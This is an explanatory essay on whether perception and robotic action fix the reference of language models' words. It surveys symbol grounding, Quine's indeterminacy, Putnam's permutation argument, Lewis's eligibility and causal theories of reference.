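# Does giving language models perception and action settle what their words refer to?

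## What it means for a model's words to have a referent

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or property it picks out, which is called its referent. The name "Paris" refers to a city, and the noun "dog" refers to dogs. Some meaningful expressions have no referent. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a paper on the status of machine-written text, gives the example of "was born" and reserves reference for nouns.

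Philosophers developed their theories of reference for human speakers, and language models raise again the question of what makes words refer to things. A language model is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It learns to predict how a text continues. It can write fluently about dogs, although dogs have affected it only through what people wrote. Engineers now also give many models images, cameras or robot bodies, and one might expect these additions to settle what the models' words refer to.

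### Whether a word refers, and whether it refers to one thing

Most of the debate about language models concerns whether their words refer at all. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the answers into five positions. The most sceptical is that a model has only syntax, meaning patterns of which word forms follow which. A slightly less sceptical position is that it also has relations among expressions, such as buying a car implying buying a vehicle, but that its words still don't refer. The other three positions allow for reference but differ on its source, which might be a match between the structure of the model's internal states and the structure of the world, the model's place in a chain of communication that runs back through human text, or the feedback that people give chatbots during training. Søgaard's own view combines structural match with communicative chains.

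If either of the sceptical positions is right, there is no point in asking what a model's "dog" refers to. The question is still open under any of the other positions, because an argument that the word refers to something does not establish whether it refers to dogs, mammals or pictures of dogs.

Reference is indeterminate when no fact makes one candidate rather than another the referent. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* (2025) discusses the radical form of this thesis, on which it is indeterminate whether "London" refers to a city in England or to a dormant volcano in Africa, and distinguishes it from the view that there is no such relation as reference. Nimtz (2005) argues instead that the first view leads to the second, because if a name is equally about countless different objects, speakers cannot use it to pick out certain things rather than others. The dispute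 matters mainly for the radical form. When indeterminacy is limited, speakers can still largely use words to pick things out, since a word that is indeterminate between dogs and mammals still excludes teapots.

A word's reference is indeterminate when no fact settles what it refers to, so more evidence would not help. This is easy to confuse with ignorance. Nobody knows for certain which person the name "Jack the Ripper" refers to, but there was a murderer, and better evidence could identify him.

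Ordinary ambiguity is a different problem from indeterminacy. "Paris" names one city in France and another in Texas, and Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, observes that language models can distinguish the two. A robot faces ambiguity when someone tells it to pick up "the block" and there are three blocks on the table. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (2016) tested an artificial agent in scenes like this, with more and more distractor objects. The agent asked questions when it needed to and eventually found the right object for every expression in the test. Questions work in such cases because the speaker already has one block in mind. It is less clear that questions can resolve indeterminacy, because the answer is more words and gestures, and the same doubt can arise about what those refer to.

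### Five kinds of indeterminacy in the word "dog"

Suppose a model receives images from a camera pointed at a beagle named Rex and outputs the word "dog". What the word refers to could still be unsettled for at least five reasons.

Permutation indeterminacy concerns interpretations of a whole language, where an interpretation assigns referents to all the words. On the expected interpretation, "Rex" refers to the dog Rex and "dog" applies to dogs. We can build a second interpretation using a rule *p* that swaps Rex with a certain teapot and leaves every other object unchanged. If a name referred to *x* on the first interpretation, it refers to *p*(*x*) on the second, and if a predicate applied to *x*, it now applies to *p*(*x*). "Rex" then refers to the teapot, and "dog" applies to the teapot and to all dogs except Rex. "Rex is a dog" remains true because "dog" now applies to the teapot. If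 relational words such as "chases" are reinterpreted in the same way, every other sentence keeps its truth value too. We therefore can't use the truth of sentences to choose the expected interpretation over the second.

In individuation indeterminacy, the candidate referents all occupy the same region of the world. "Dog" might apply to whole dogs, to undetached parts of dogs, or to dog-stages, which are brief slices of a dog's life. Any photograph of a dog is also a photograph of dog parts and of a dog-stage. The classic example is Quine's invented word "gavagai", uttered as a rabbit runs past.

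Rex is also a beagle, a dog, a mammal and an animal. Contact with this one sample does not settle which of these kinds "dog" names, or whether it is a name for Rex alone. Philosophers call this level-of-kind indeterminacy the qua problem (Latin *qua*, "as"), because the question is whether the word attaches to Rex as a dog or as a mammal.

Causal-chain indeterminacy, or the distality problem, arises because Rex affects the model through a chain of causes. Light reflects from the dog to the camera, the sensor converts it into an array of pixel values, and the array produces a pattern of activity inside the network. The dog, the light and the array all cause that pattern, and it might represent any of them. If the output "dog" gets its referent from the pattern, the word's referent is indeterminate in the same way.

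Finally, conflicting-source indeterminacy can arise when different routes connect a word to different things. Imagine that a model first learned "dog" from human text, and that engineers then trained it on images whose labellers had repeatedly mistaken foxes for dogs. The text connects the word to dogs, while the images connect it to both dogs and foxes. The names people use have a similar weakness. In the encyclopedia article *Historical–causal theories*, Devitt (1998) notes that speakers typically ground a name in its bearer through many perceptual encounters, and that confusions and mistakes can be part of the causal network underlying the name.

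### Why perception looked like the cure

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer can have meaning in themselves, and not merely for the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his illustration, in which a learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads from one string of meaningless shapes to another, and the learner never reaches anything the words stand for.

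Harnad aimed the problem at the symbolic AI of his day, programs that manipulated discrete symbols by explicit rules. He proposed to solve it by tying the symbols to two kinds of representation derived from the senses. Iconic representations depict the shapes that objects project onto a sensory surface. Categorical representations keep the sensory features that stay constant across a category, so that a system can tell the category's members from other things. He expected neural networks to supply both. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sums up his proposal as a direct link between symbols and perception. It proposes a rival view, that the right patterns of co-occurrence among words are enough, provided those patterns have the right causes.

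Thirty years later, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but the octopus has never encountered the coconuts and trees that the castaways discuss, and the intuition is that its replies mean something only to the people who read them. In Bender and Koller's version, the octopus eventually fails, for example when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this ending because current language models often give plausible answers to such questions.

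Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, above all the speaker's communicative intent. The octopus has no access to what the castaways intend, just as it has no access to coconuts. Still, in both stories the learner has symbols but no contact with the world, so the obvious remedy seems to be to show the dictionary reader a dog or give the octopus a view of the island.

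That remedy addresses a total lack of contact with the world. Neither story shows how much a particular contact would settle about what a word refers to. If an octopus watched a castaway hold up a coconut and send the signal "coconut", it would have a connection to the world, but whether the signal referred to coconuts, fruit or food would still be unsettled.

### Five senses of "grounding"

The question is hard partly because researchers use the word "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, using a system's internal representation of the word "dog" as an example.

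- Referential grounding connects the representation to its referent, a dog. It is whatever makes a representation be about something in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding links the representation to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding links it to the representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do in conversation to make sure that they are using "dog" in the same way.
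- Epistemic grounding links the word to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They argue for the first by elimination. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to an image, but something must then explain why the image is about a dog. Relational grounding ties words to other words, but indefinitely many coherent networks of words are possible, so something outside the network must explain why one of them suits our world. The contents that speakers share in conversation and the entries in a database are also representations, so they raise the same question. Only referential grounding avoids explaining one representation by appeal to another. But the term only names what a theory has to explain, and calling a word referentially grounded does not explain what grounds it or in which candidate the grounding occurs.

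Coelho Mollo and Millière reinforce the point with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's words would have very rich sensorimotor grounding. But the network would learn from records of people's interactions with the world rather than from its own, much as a language model learns from people's texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that such grounding does not by itself bring referential grounding. They concede that the recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference of degree.

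The elimination argument is less secure if "sensorimotor grounding" also covers direct contact between a sensor and the world, a second sense that Rhee reports in a summary of the paper's final version. A camera chip is in contact with the world through light, so one cannot object that it only links one representation to another. The objection must instead be that physical contact alone is not representation, just as smoke carries information about fire without representing it for anyone.

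### How four types of model learn

A text-only model learns in two stages, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector). During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, *P*(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁), and a procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the prediction error. The training text often runs to trillions of words. During posttraining, engineers train the model further on sample exchanges and on responses that people have ranked. Dogs affect such a model only by affecting people who then write. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) calls any grounding available to the model "human-delivered". Causal theories of reference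 address whether a word can inherit its referent by this route.

A contrastive image-text model learns to match pictures with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of matching pairs become more similar and those of all other pairings in the batch less similar. A picture of a beagle ends up close to captions that mention dogs. CLIP writes no text, so its "word" for dogs is the vector it computes for the string "dog". Light from real dogs reached the cameras that took the pictures, so the pictures link CLIP to dogs by a shorter path than prose does. But people chose what to photograph and how to caption it. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that images may still give a model more direct access to some properties,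 such as shape, than language does.

Current vision-language models, trained on text and images, can answer questions about a picture. In a common design, an image network converts the picture into a series of vectors, and another component converts these into the format the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then learns to predict text that follows a mixture of images and words, and posttraining proceeds much as before. The training images are normally recordings, but in use the same model may receive a live camera feed, so that a dog in the room is causing its current input. This difference matters for theories that explain reference by a system's history.

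A vision-language-action model adds a robot's movements. Engineers train it on camera images, verbal instructions, readings of the robot's joint positions, and records of movements that carried out a task, and it learns to output the next movements. The causal path now runs in both directions, because the model's output can move the thing it has just received an image of. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series are models of this type. Earlier systems such as SayCan used a language model to help choose a robot's next step, but *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that the language models in these systems had learned from text alone, before anyone connected them to a robot. Knowing that a model is connected to a robot therefore tells us little about what its words refer to until we know whether the robot's experience changed the model's weights.

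### Three answers

Perception and action each open a new channel through which the world affects the model or the model affects the world. One answer, which continues Harnad's line of thought, is that new channels narrow the range of things a model's words could refer to. *Talking About Large Language Models* describes how human speakers settle disagreements by consulting the world, and so "triangulate" on objective reality. A system with a camera could in principle do something similar. If it applies "dog" to a cat, someone can correct it with the cat in view.

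The opposite answer is that perception and action add candidates for what a word refers to. Text connects "dog" to whatever human writers were discussing when they used it. A camera also connects the word to images of dogs, to patterns of pixels and to anything the labellers took for a dog, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which of these the word refers to when they differ.

According to the third answer, perception and action do neither unless training gives the model's internal states the right function. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) requires that a state carry information about something in the world and that a history of selection have given it the function of doing so. It holds that text-only models can meet both conditions. In a Brains Blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to newer systems. They say that a model that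 receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels if it lacks the right learning history, and that attaching a language model to a robot body gives the model no new power to refer. They find vision-language-action models more interesting, because training can favour internal states that help to bring about a successful movement. They also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. In that case, training might give the model's "dog" a single referent other than dogs.

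These answers conflict only when they concern the same kind of indeterminacy. A camera could help decide whether "dog" refers to dogs or to mammals, add the image of the dog as a new candidate referent, and make no difference to whether the word refers to dogs or to dog-stages.

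## Logical arguments that many interpretations fit the same words

One of the most influential arguments for indeterminacy concerns someone who already has the evidence that a camera might seem to give a model about what its words refer to. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit".

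### A linguist who can see the rabbit

The linguist can test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. Suppose the speaker agrees whenever a rabbit is in view and never otherwise. Quine accepts that the linguist may then translate the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as "Rabbit", said to report that a rabbit is there, but he denies that this settles which things the word "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to whole rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits, or to undetached parts of rabbits. It might also name the fusion of all rabbits, a single scattered object made up of every rabbit, or the property of being a rabbit. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, so the speaker would agree in the same situations whichever one the word referred to.

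Pointing alone doesn't show what "gavagai" refers to, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it, a part of it and a portion of the fusion of all rabbits. The linguist would also have to ask about identity. She might point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" An ear and a foot are different parts, so a yes would rule out parts if she knew which native expression means "the same". But if the expression she used means "part of the same rabbit as", yes is the correct answer even though "gavagai" applies to parts. Quine claims more generally that a translator can keep any of the candidates by "compensatorily juggling" the translation of identity and related words.

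A camera puts a model, at best, in the linguist's position. The labels on its training images record only when people would agree to "dog". A robot can also walk around Rex and touch him, but it always touches a part of him during a stage of his life.

On Quine's account, observation can rule out some interpretations of a word. A speaker shown a horse will agree to "mammal" and disagree with "dog", so a wide enough range of examples separates the two words. Quine also grants that we can find out which stimulations an animal treats as similar by training it to respond to them. But observation doesn't settle whether two pointings pick out one thing or two. A camera could therefore help determine how broad a kind a word names, but not what counts as a single thing of that kind.

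### Replacing every referent at once

Quine's essay "Ontological Relativity" (1968) added a more general argument based on proxy functions, which are rules that pair every object with a substitute and never give two objects the same one. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument for the view that reference is indeterminate. A course handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), illustrates it with the sentence "Harry is tall" and a function that pairs each object with the rest of the world. The sentence is still true if "Harry" refers to the whole world minus Harry and "is tall" applies to the world minus any tall thing.

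People point at Harry, not at the rest of the world, when they teach his name, but the direction of someone's finger does not by itself settle what they are indicating. Quine notes in his essay that we sometimes point at one thing to indicate another, as when a driver points at the fuel gauge to show that there is petrol in the tank. He calls this deferred ostension.

Hilary Putnam used a version in which the substitutes come from the original set of objects, so the function only shuffles them, which makes it a permutation. Button and Walsh (2016) present the general technique behind it, the "push-through construction", in *Structure and Categoricity*. An example is a world that contains only three objects: Rex the dog, Tom the cat, and a teapot named Polly. On the expected interpretation, each name refers to its usual bearer, "dog" applies to Rex alone, and "chases" holds only between Rex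 and Tom, in that order. Three objects have 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations, counting the one that moves nothing, and each produces an interpretation.

| | "Rex" refers to | "Tom" refers to | "Polly" refers to | "dog" applies to | "chases" holds of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rex | Tom | the teapot | Rex | Rex and Tom |
| 2 | Tom | Rex | the teapot | Tom | Tom and Rex |
| 3 | the teapot | Tom | Rex | the teapot | the teapot and Tom |
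| 4 | Rex | the teapot | Tom | Rex | Rex and the teapot |
| 5 | Tom | the teapot | Rex | Tom | Tom and the teapot |
| 6 | the teapot | Rex | Tom | the teapot | the teapot and Rex |

"Rex chases Tom" is true in every row, and "Tom is a dog" is false in every row. To prove that every other sentence also has the same truth value in every row, call the expected interpretation *I* and let *p* be any of the six permutations. The new interpretation *I*\* replaces each object *x* with *p*(*x*) in what every name, predicate and relational word refers to, as in the earlier swap of Rex and a teapot.

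If "Rex" refers to *x* on *I*, then "Rex is a dog" is true on *I*\* exactly when *p*(*x*) is the substitute for something "dog" applies to on *I*. Since *p* never gives two objects the same substitute, this happens exactly when "dog" applies to *x* on *I*, and so exactly when the sentence is true on *I*. The same reasoning covers other simple sentences, such as "Rex chases Tom".

The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so these sentences keep their truth values too. "Everything is a dog" is true on *I*\* when the substitutes for dogs include every object. Under *p*, each object is the substitute for exactly one object, so this happens exactly when every object is a dog on *I*. In sentences with several uses of "every" and "some", the objects that satisfy each component on *I*\* are the substitutes for the objects that satisfy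 it on *I*, so we can repeat the argument one component at a time.

The same proof works for larger domains. A domain of ten objects has 10! = 3,628,800 permutations. Even if we knew the truth value of every sentence in a language, we couldn't work out from that alone what any name in it refers to. Unlike the rabbit-part translation, a permutation doesn't require us to reinterpret the word "same", because *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the same object exactly when *x* and *y* are.

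### Cats and cherries

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam reinterprets the sentence "A cat is on a mat" so that what "cat" and "mat" refer to depends on the circumstances. His example answers the objection that a permuted interpretation would get the truth values wrong if the facts were different.

- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.
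- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cats and "mat" to mats.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks, which are particles smaller than an atom.

In the first case, the reinterpreted sentence is true because a cherry is on a tree. In the second, it is true because a cat is on a mat. In the third, it is false because no cherry is ever on a quark. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. Our world is an example of the first case, so under this reinterpretation "cat" applies to cherries here.

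PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam, who did not believe that "cat" might refer to cherries, meant this absurd result to count against metaphysical realism. Metaphysical realists hold that the world is the way it is independently of our theories, so even a theory that passed every possible test might be false.

Putnam's argument also takes observation into account. Azzouni points out that Putnam always introduces the argument by discussing two sorts of constraint on reference. Theoretical constraints fix the truth values of a set of sentences. Operational constraints connect sentences with observations, as when a moving voltmeter needle counts in favour of "Current is flowing through this wire". A model trained to output "dog" when a dog is in front of its camera has gained an operational constraint. But operational constraints only affect which sentences we should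 accept, and a permuted interpretation makes the same sentences true. If perception affected reference only in this way, it would not reduce permutation indeterminacy.

### Why matching structure is not enough

Søgaard's account of reference relies partly on a match between the structure of a model's internal states and that of the world. Bertrand Russell made a similar proposal, that we know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing of its qualities. Long before Putnam, the mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if we knew only structure, we would know almost nothing.

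He first defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation *R* holds between members of the first exactly when a relation *S* holds between their partners in the second. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two dots whose people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a line on paper is nothing like knowing someone.

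Suppose we are told only that some relation gives the world a certain structure. Newman argued that any collection with the right number of members can be arranged to have that structure, because we can always define a relation that does it. So we have learned only how many things there are. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, says that Newman's objection anticipated the core of Putnam's argument.

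Newman argues that allowing only "real" relations, and ruling out those that are merely lists of pairs, would not solve the problem. He considers four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure in which *a* is related to each of the others but they are not related to one another. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" produces this structure, and although it is trivial, it isn't just a list of pairs. We would therefore have to rule out trivial relations too, and Newman sees no way to do that when all we know about relations is which things they connect. His own solution is that we directly know one relation, which he calls "causal proximity". Roughly, it holds between two events that are next to or overlap each other in space and time. This saves Russell's theory but gives up the claim that we know only structure.

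Despite the objection, a structural match can be surprising if the relation is chosen in advance. Researchers who compare the internal structures of two models do choose it in advance, for example the degree of similarity between the vectors for two words. But a theory of reference must also explain why the model's states represent a particular relation in the world, and the researchers' choice of that relation can't be the explanation. Newman's solution appeals to direct knowledge of a causal relation, which makes perception look promising. However, *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that a generalised version of his objection challenges every causal theory of perception. If so, we can't assume that perception has determinate objects that words can then refer to.

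### Is a causal constraint just more theory?

The obvious reply to Putnam is that cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "A word refers to the things that cause people to use it" to everything else we believe. A permutation gives new referents to "cause" and "refer" along with all the other words, so the added sentence is still true. In Putnam's view, it therefore can't exclude any interpretation that we couldn't exclude before.

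Lewis thinks this misunderstands what a constraint is. The causal theorist requires that the referents an interpretation assigns really are connected to the words by the right causes, not that the interpretation makes the sentence about causes true. Reinterpreting "cause" doesn't make cherries cause uses of "cat", just as reinterpreting "kilo" doesn't make a person who weighs ninety kilos lighter. Button and Walsh agree that if causation fixes reference, then reinterpreting the word "causation" is misinterpreting it.

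Lewis, following Devitt, suggests that Putnam's answer seems so strong because the rules of debate favour the sceptic. The sceptic asks how determinate reference is possible, and the realist describes a constraint. The sceptic then asks what gives the words of that description their reference. Repeating the first answer begs the question, and a different answer lets the sceptic ask again. The realist can't win this exchange but may still have described the constraint correctly.

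Lewis also traces Putnam's answer to a deeper idea, that words refer as they do only because we decide they will. If that were so, every constraint on reference would be something we say or think, and so just more theory. Lewis concludes that our decisions do not settle how reference works.

Lewis's reply convincingly shows that a constraint on reference could work without anyone stating it, but not that any particular constraint applies. He infers that there must be one because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible, which will not persuade someone who accepts that conclusion.

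How a camera affects what a model's words refer to depends on which theory of reference is correct. Suppose a model's words refer to whatever would make the largest share of its outputs true. The camera then supplies more data for an interpretation to fit, and a permutation can reassign the referents of the words for images and pixels as easily as those of "dog". But light from a dog also reaches the camera chip and changes the state of the network, regardless of how anyone interprets any words. If the correct theory of reference gives weight to such events, an interpretation that assigns cherries to "dog" fails. The camera is the same under both theories, so adding it doesn't show which one is correct.

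This kind of constraint doesn't obviously require a sensor, either. The causal chain from dogs through human writers to a text-only model is also a fact outside the theory, and it doesn't run through cherries. A camera would be needed only if reference required a shorter or more direct chain, and causal theories of naming disagree about whether it does.

### Eligible referents

Lewis answers Putnam without relying on causes. He suggests that some things are more "eligible" to be referents than others, because some classes of things reflect real similarities in nature and most do not. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, green things are less eligible than either, and "grue" things are less eligible still. In one common definition, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or else blue. Lewis allows that even a bad candidate can be a referent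 when there is good reason for it, since philosophers do use the word "grue".

On Lewis's view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making what we say true and assigning eligible referents. Most permutations assign much less eligible ones. If we swap Rex with a teapot, for example, "dog" applies to the teapot and every dog except Rex, which is not a natural class. Interpreting "dog" as applying to dogs makes the same sentences true and assigns the word a far more eligible class. Lewis takes eligibility to be a fact about the world, so Putnam can't dismiss it as just more theory.

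The proposal does much less to resolve individuation indeterminacy. Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit-stages, undetached rabbit parts and the fusion of all rabbits seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. It may not help much with the level of kind either, because dogs and mammals are both natural classes. Sentences such as "Horses are mammals but not dogs" can separate the two, however, once we have excluded the permutations. Eligibility might help when sources conflict. If a model's images connected "dog" to both dogs and foxes, the class of dogs alone would be more natural than the combined class.

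Lewis's way of measuring eligibility is also open to doubt. He ranks the fundamental properties of physics highest, and ranks other classes lower the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to those properties. The chain for dogs must be extremely long, so an unintended interpretation with shorter definitions might score better. Williams (2007) regards eligibility as the best reply available to defenders of theories that select referents by an interpretation's overall fit, but does not think it fully succeeds.

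If Lewis's proposal works, it doesn't require perception. He says that eligibility depends on the referents, not on the speaker's causal connections to them, so the class of dogs is no more natural for a model with a camera than for a text-only model.

### How words combine

Other replies to Quine try to show that the rabbit-part translation fails once we look beyond single words. Gareth Evans (1975), in *Identity and Predication*, asked what happens when a word like "rabbit" combines with a predicate like "white". We can adapt his argument by supposing that Rex is brown with one white paw. English speakers would not call him a white dog. But if "dog" applied to undetached dog parts and "white" applied to white things, then "white dog" would apply to the paw, and speakers should agree that there is a white dog in front of them.

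Quine's translator can avoid this by reinterpreting "white" so that it applies to a dog part only when the whole dog is white. Other predicates must then be reinterpreted in a similar way. Each adjustment relies on the boundaries of the whole dog, even though "dog" supposedly doesn't refer to whole dogs. Evans concludes that the ordinary interpretation better explains which combinations of words speakers accept. Dog-stages raise a similar problem, because "That dog was small and is now large" describes something that lasts through a change, and a brief stage does not. The translator would have to reinterpret the past tense to refer to earlier stages of the same dog.

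Quine's adjustments are good enough if an interpretation only has to match the truth values of sentences, but they count against it if it also has to explain why speakers combine words as they do. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, examines rival schemes on which "rabbit" refers to rabbits, to their temporal slices or to their undetached parts. How much adjustment each scheme needs depends on the words and constructions it has to interpret, because a scheme that handles "white" easily may still have trouble with counting or tense.

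Jerry Fodor took a related approach in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He held that what a representation is about depends on the information it carries, but he recognised that information alone can't separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, since one is never present without the other. He therefore looked at how a speaker joins predicates with "and". Nothing is both a dog and a head, but Rex's left ear is an undetached part of both a dog and a head. If "dog" and "head" applied to undetached parts, a speaker who understood "and" in the usual way should accept that the ear is both "a dog" and "a head", yet English speakers reject this.

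A defender of Quine can reply that "and" might need reinterpreting too. Fodor answers that we can identify "and" by the inferences a speaker makes with it, such as inferring that a thing is white from the claim that it is white and heavy. The defender can then ask whether those inferences determine how "and" joins predicates, or only how it joins whole sentences. The test of joining predicates with "and" also seems less able to rule out stages than parts. Every puppy is a dog and every puppy-stage is a dog-stage, so joining "puppy" and "dog" doesn't show whether the words refer to animals or to their stages.

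If these arguments succeed, they narrow individuation indeterminacy using evidence that text largely contains. People write about "a brown dog with one white paw" and don't call the same animal a white dog. A text-only model can learn this pattern from descriptions, though a camera would let us test whether a model keeps to it when viewing Rex. Young children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object, which suggests that a preference in the learner, rather than something visible in the scene, partly settles the matter for them.

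Evans's and Fodor's arguments don't rule out permutations. On a permuted interpretation, the things that are both "white" and "dogs" are exactly the substitutes for white dogs, so both interpretations fit every combination of words equally well. We need something else to exclude permutations, such as a causal constraint or Lewis's eligibility.

Merely requiring a word's referent to be among the causes of its use does not rule out every permutation. One permutation swaps each dog with all the light it reflects during its life and leaves everything else in place. Every sentence keeps its truth value, but "dog" now applies to bodies of light. Unlike cherries, light from dogs causes a model with a camera to output "dog", so the constraint allows this interpretation. Eligibility might exclude it, since the light reflected by black dogs and white dogs has little in common apart from its source.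 Otherwise, a causal theory needs a way to pick out the referent from among the causes, and a camera adds to those causes.

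## Causal theories: whether more connections to the world narrow or widen the choice

Causal theories of reference hold that a word refers to a thing because the right chain of events connects the two. Philosophers developed these theories largely to explain how people can refer to things they have never perceived. Some philosophers now use them to argue that text-only models can do the same, although the theories also seem to support giving a model a camera, because a camera adds such chains.

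### How a name reaches people who never met its bearer

According to an older view, a name refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, adapts Saul Kripke's objection to this view. In Koch's example, Martha has lived for years in an isolated community and first hears of Barack Obama when someone tells her that he was not born in the United States. She can now repeat this claim, ask whether it is true, or ask who Obama is. Each time she is talking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

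Kripke's alternative, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), begins with an event that fixes a name's reference. Someone names a thing that is present, or stipulates that the name will stand for whatever fits a certain description. Other people then pick up the name from one another, and each new speaker refers to the same thing if they intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Kripke added this condition because people also reuse names, as when someone who has heard of Napoleon gives the name to a pet aardvark and so starts a new chain of speakers.

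Kripke extended the account to words for natural kinds. We can imagine people introducing "gold" as a name for the substance that makes up almost all the items in a certain sample. Putnam supported a similar view with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but each group's word referred to its own liquid because that was the liquid in the word's history. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" refers to elms, partly because they defer to experts.

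### Whether text can pass a referent on

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this picture to language models. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence in a short article and sends it in a text message. Gödel proved this, so Luke has written something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though Luke could not tell Peano from Gödel. The ants' trail refers to nobody, because no chain of uses connects it to Peano.

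A language model's training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, so it has the kind of history that the ants' trail lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't show that its words fail to refer. They compare the model to Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to use the screen competently, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

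They do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. A model might not belong to our speech community in the relevant sense, or it might lack even a minimal intention to use words as the community does. Koch tries to answer this worry without crediting models with intentions. In his view, when someone learns a name, something must ensure that their use continues earlier use. For people this is normally an intention, but Koch argues that training can do the same for a model, because it shapes the model to use words as its training texts do. Once people have learned a name, they use it more or less automatically, and it is enough that they don't intend to depart from earlier use. A model without intentions also meets this condition, since it can't intend to depart from anything.

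If Koch is right, a text-only model's "dog" refers to whatever ours does. So if no fact settles whether our "dog" applies to dogs or dog-stages, the model's word inherits that indeterminacy.

### Objections to inheritance

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, questions Koch's claim about training, doubting that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. Models represent words as vectors derived from statistics, and it is not clear that people learn words this way. Some texts also record a person looking at a beach ball and describing it as red, which a text-only model can't do. Koch could reply that the reference has to stay the same, not the learning mechanism or the speaker's abilities. Luke could not have recognised Peano either. Green allows that the argument might still work with the weaker claim that models use words in largely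 the same way.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a more basic objection. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. The count would be the same whether or not Kant meant anything by his sentences, and likewise, it argues, training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. The paper concludes that models do not join human chains of communication, and that their words refer because the designers intended to build a system that produces true answers. Some of its evidence is weak because it comes from asking ChatGPT how it works, but the point about word sequences doesn't depend on that evidence. The comparison with counting is less convincing, because training, unlike counting, produces a system that goes on using "Peano" in ways that depend on how people used it. Kripke offered only a sketch of a theory, which leaves open whether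 that kind of dependence is enough.

Green reaches Koch's conclusion with a different argument. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a "phatic act", in which someone utters words as words of a particular language and in line with its grammar, whether or not they know what the words mean. Someone who knows only that the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" consists of a noun and a verb can still say it, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs. Green argues that language models are sensitive to grammar in this way, so their words keep their usual meanings. He accepts that if the training text often uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, there may sometimes be no fact of the matter about which one a sentence refers to, though the surrounding words will usually show which is meant.

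Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the causal account covers only proper names and words for natural kinds. The history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to a thing that someone could have named, and "here" needs a speaker with a location. This limits the conclusion, but it still applies to "dog". They also note that software may split a word into pieces with no history of their own, such as "motion" and "lessness" for "motionlessness". This second objection seems less serious, since people also receive names in pieces, as letters or sounds.

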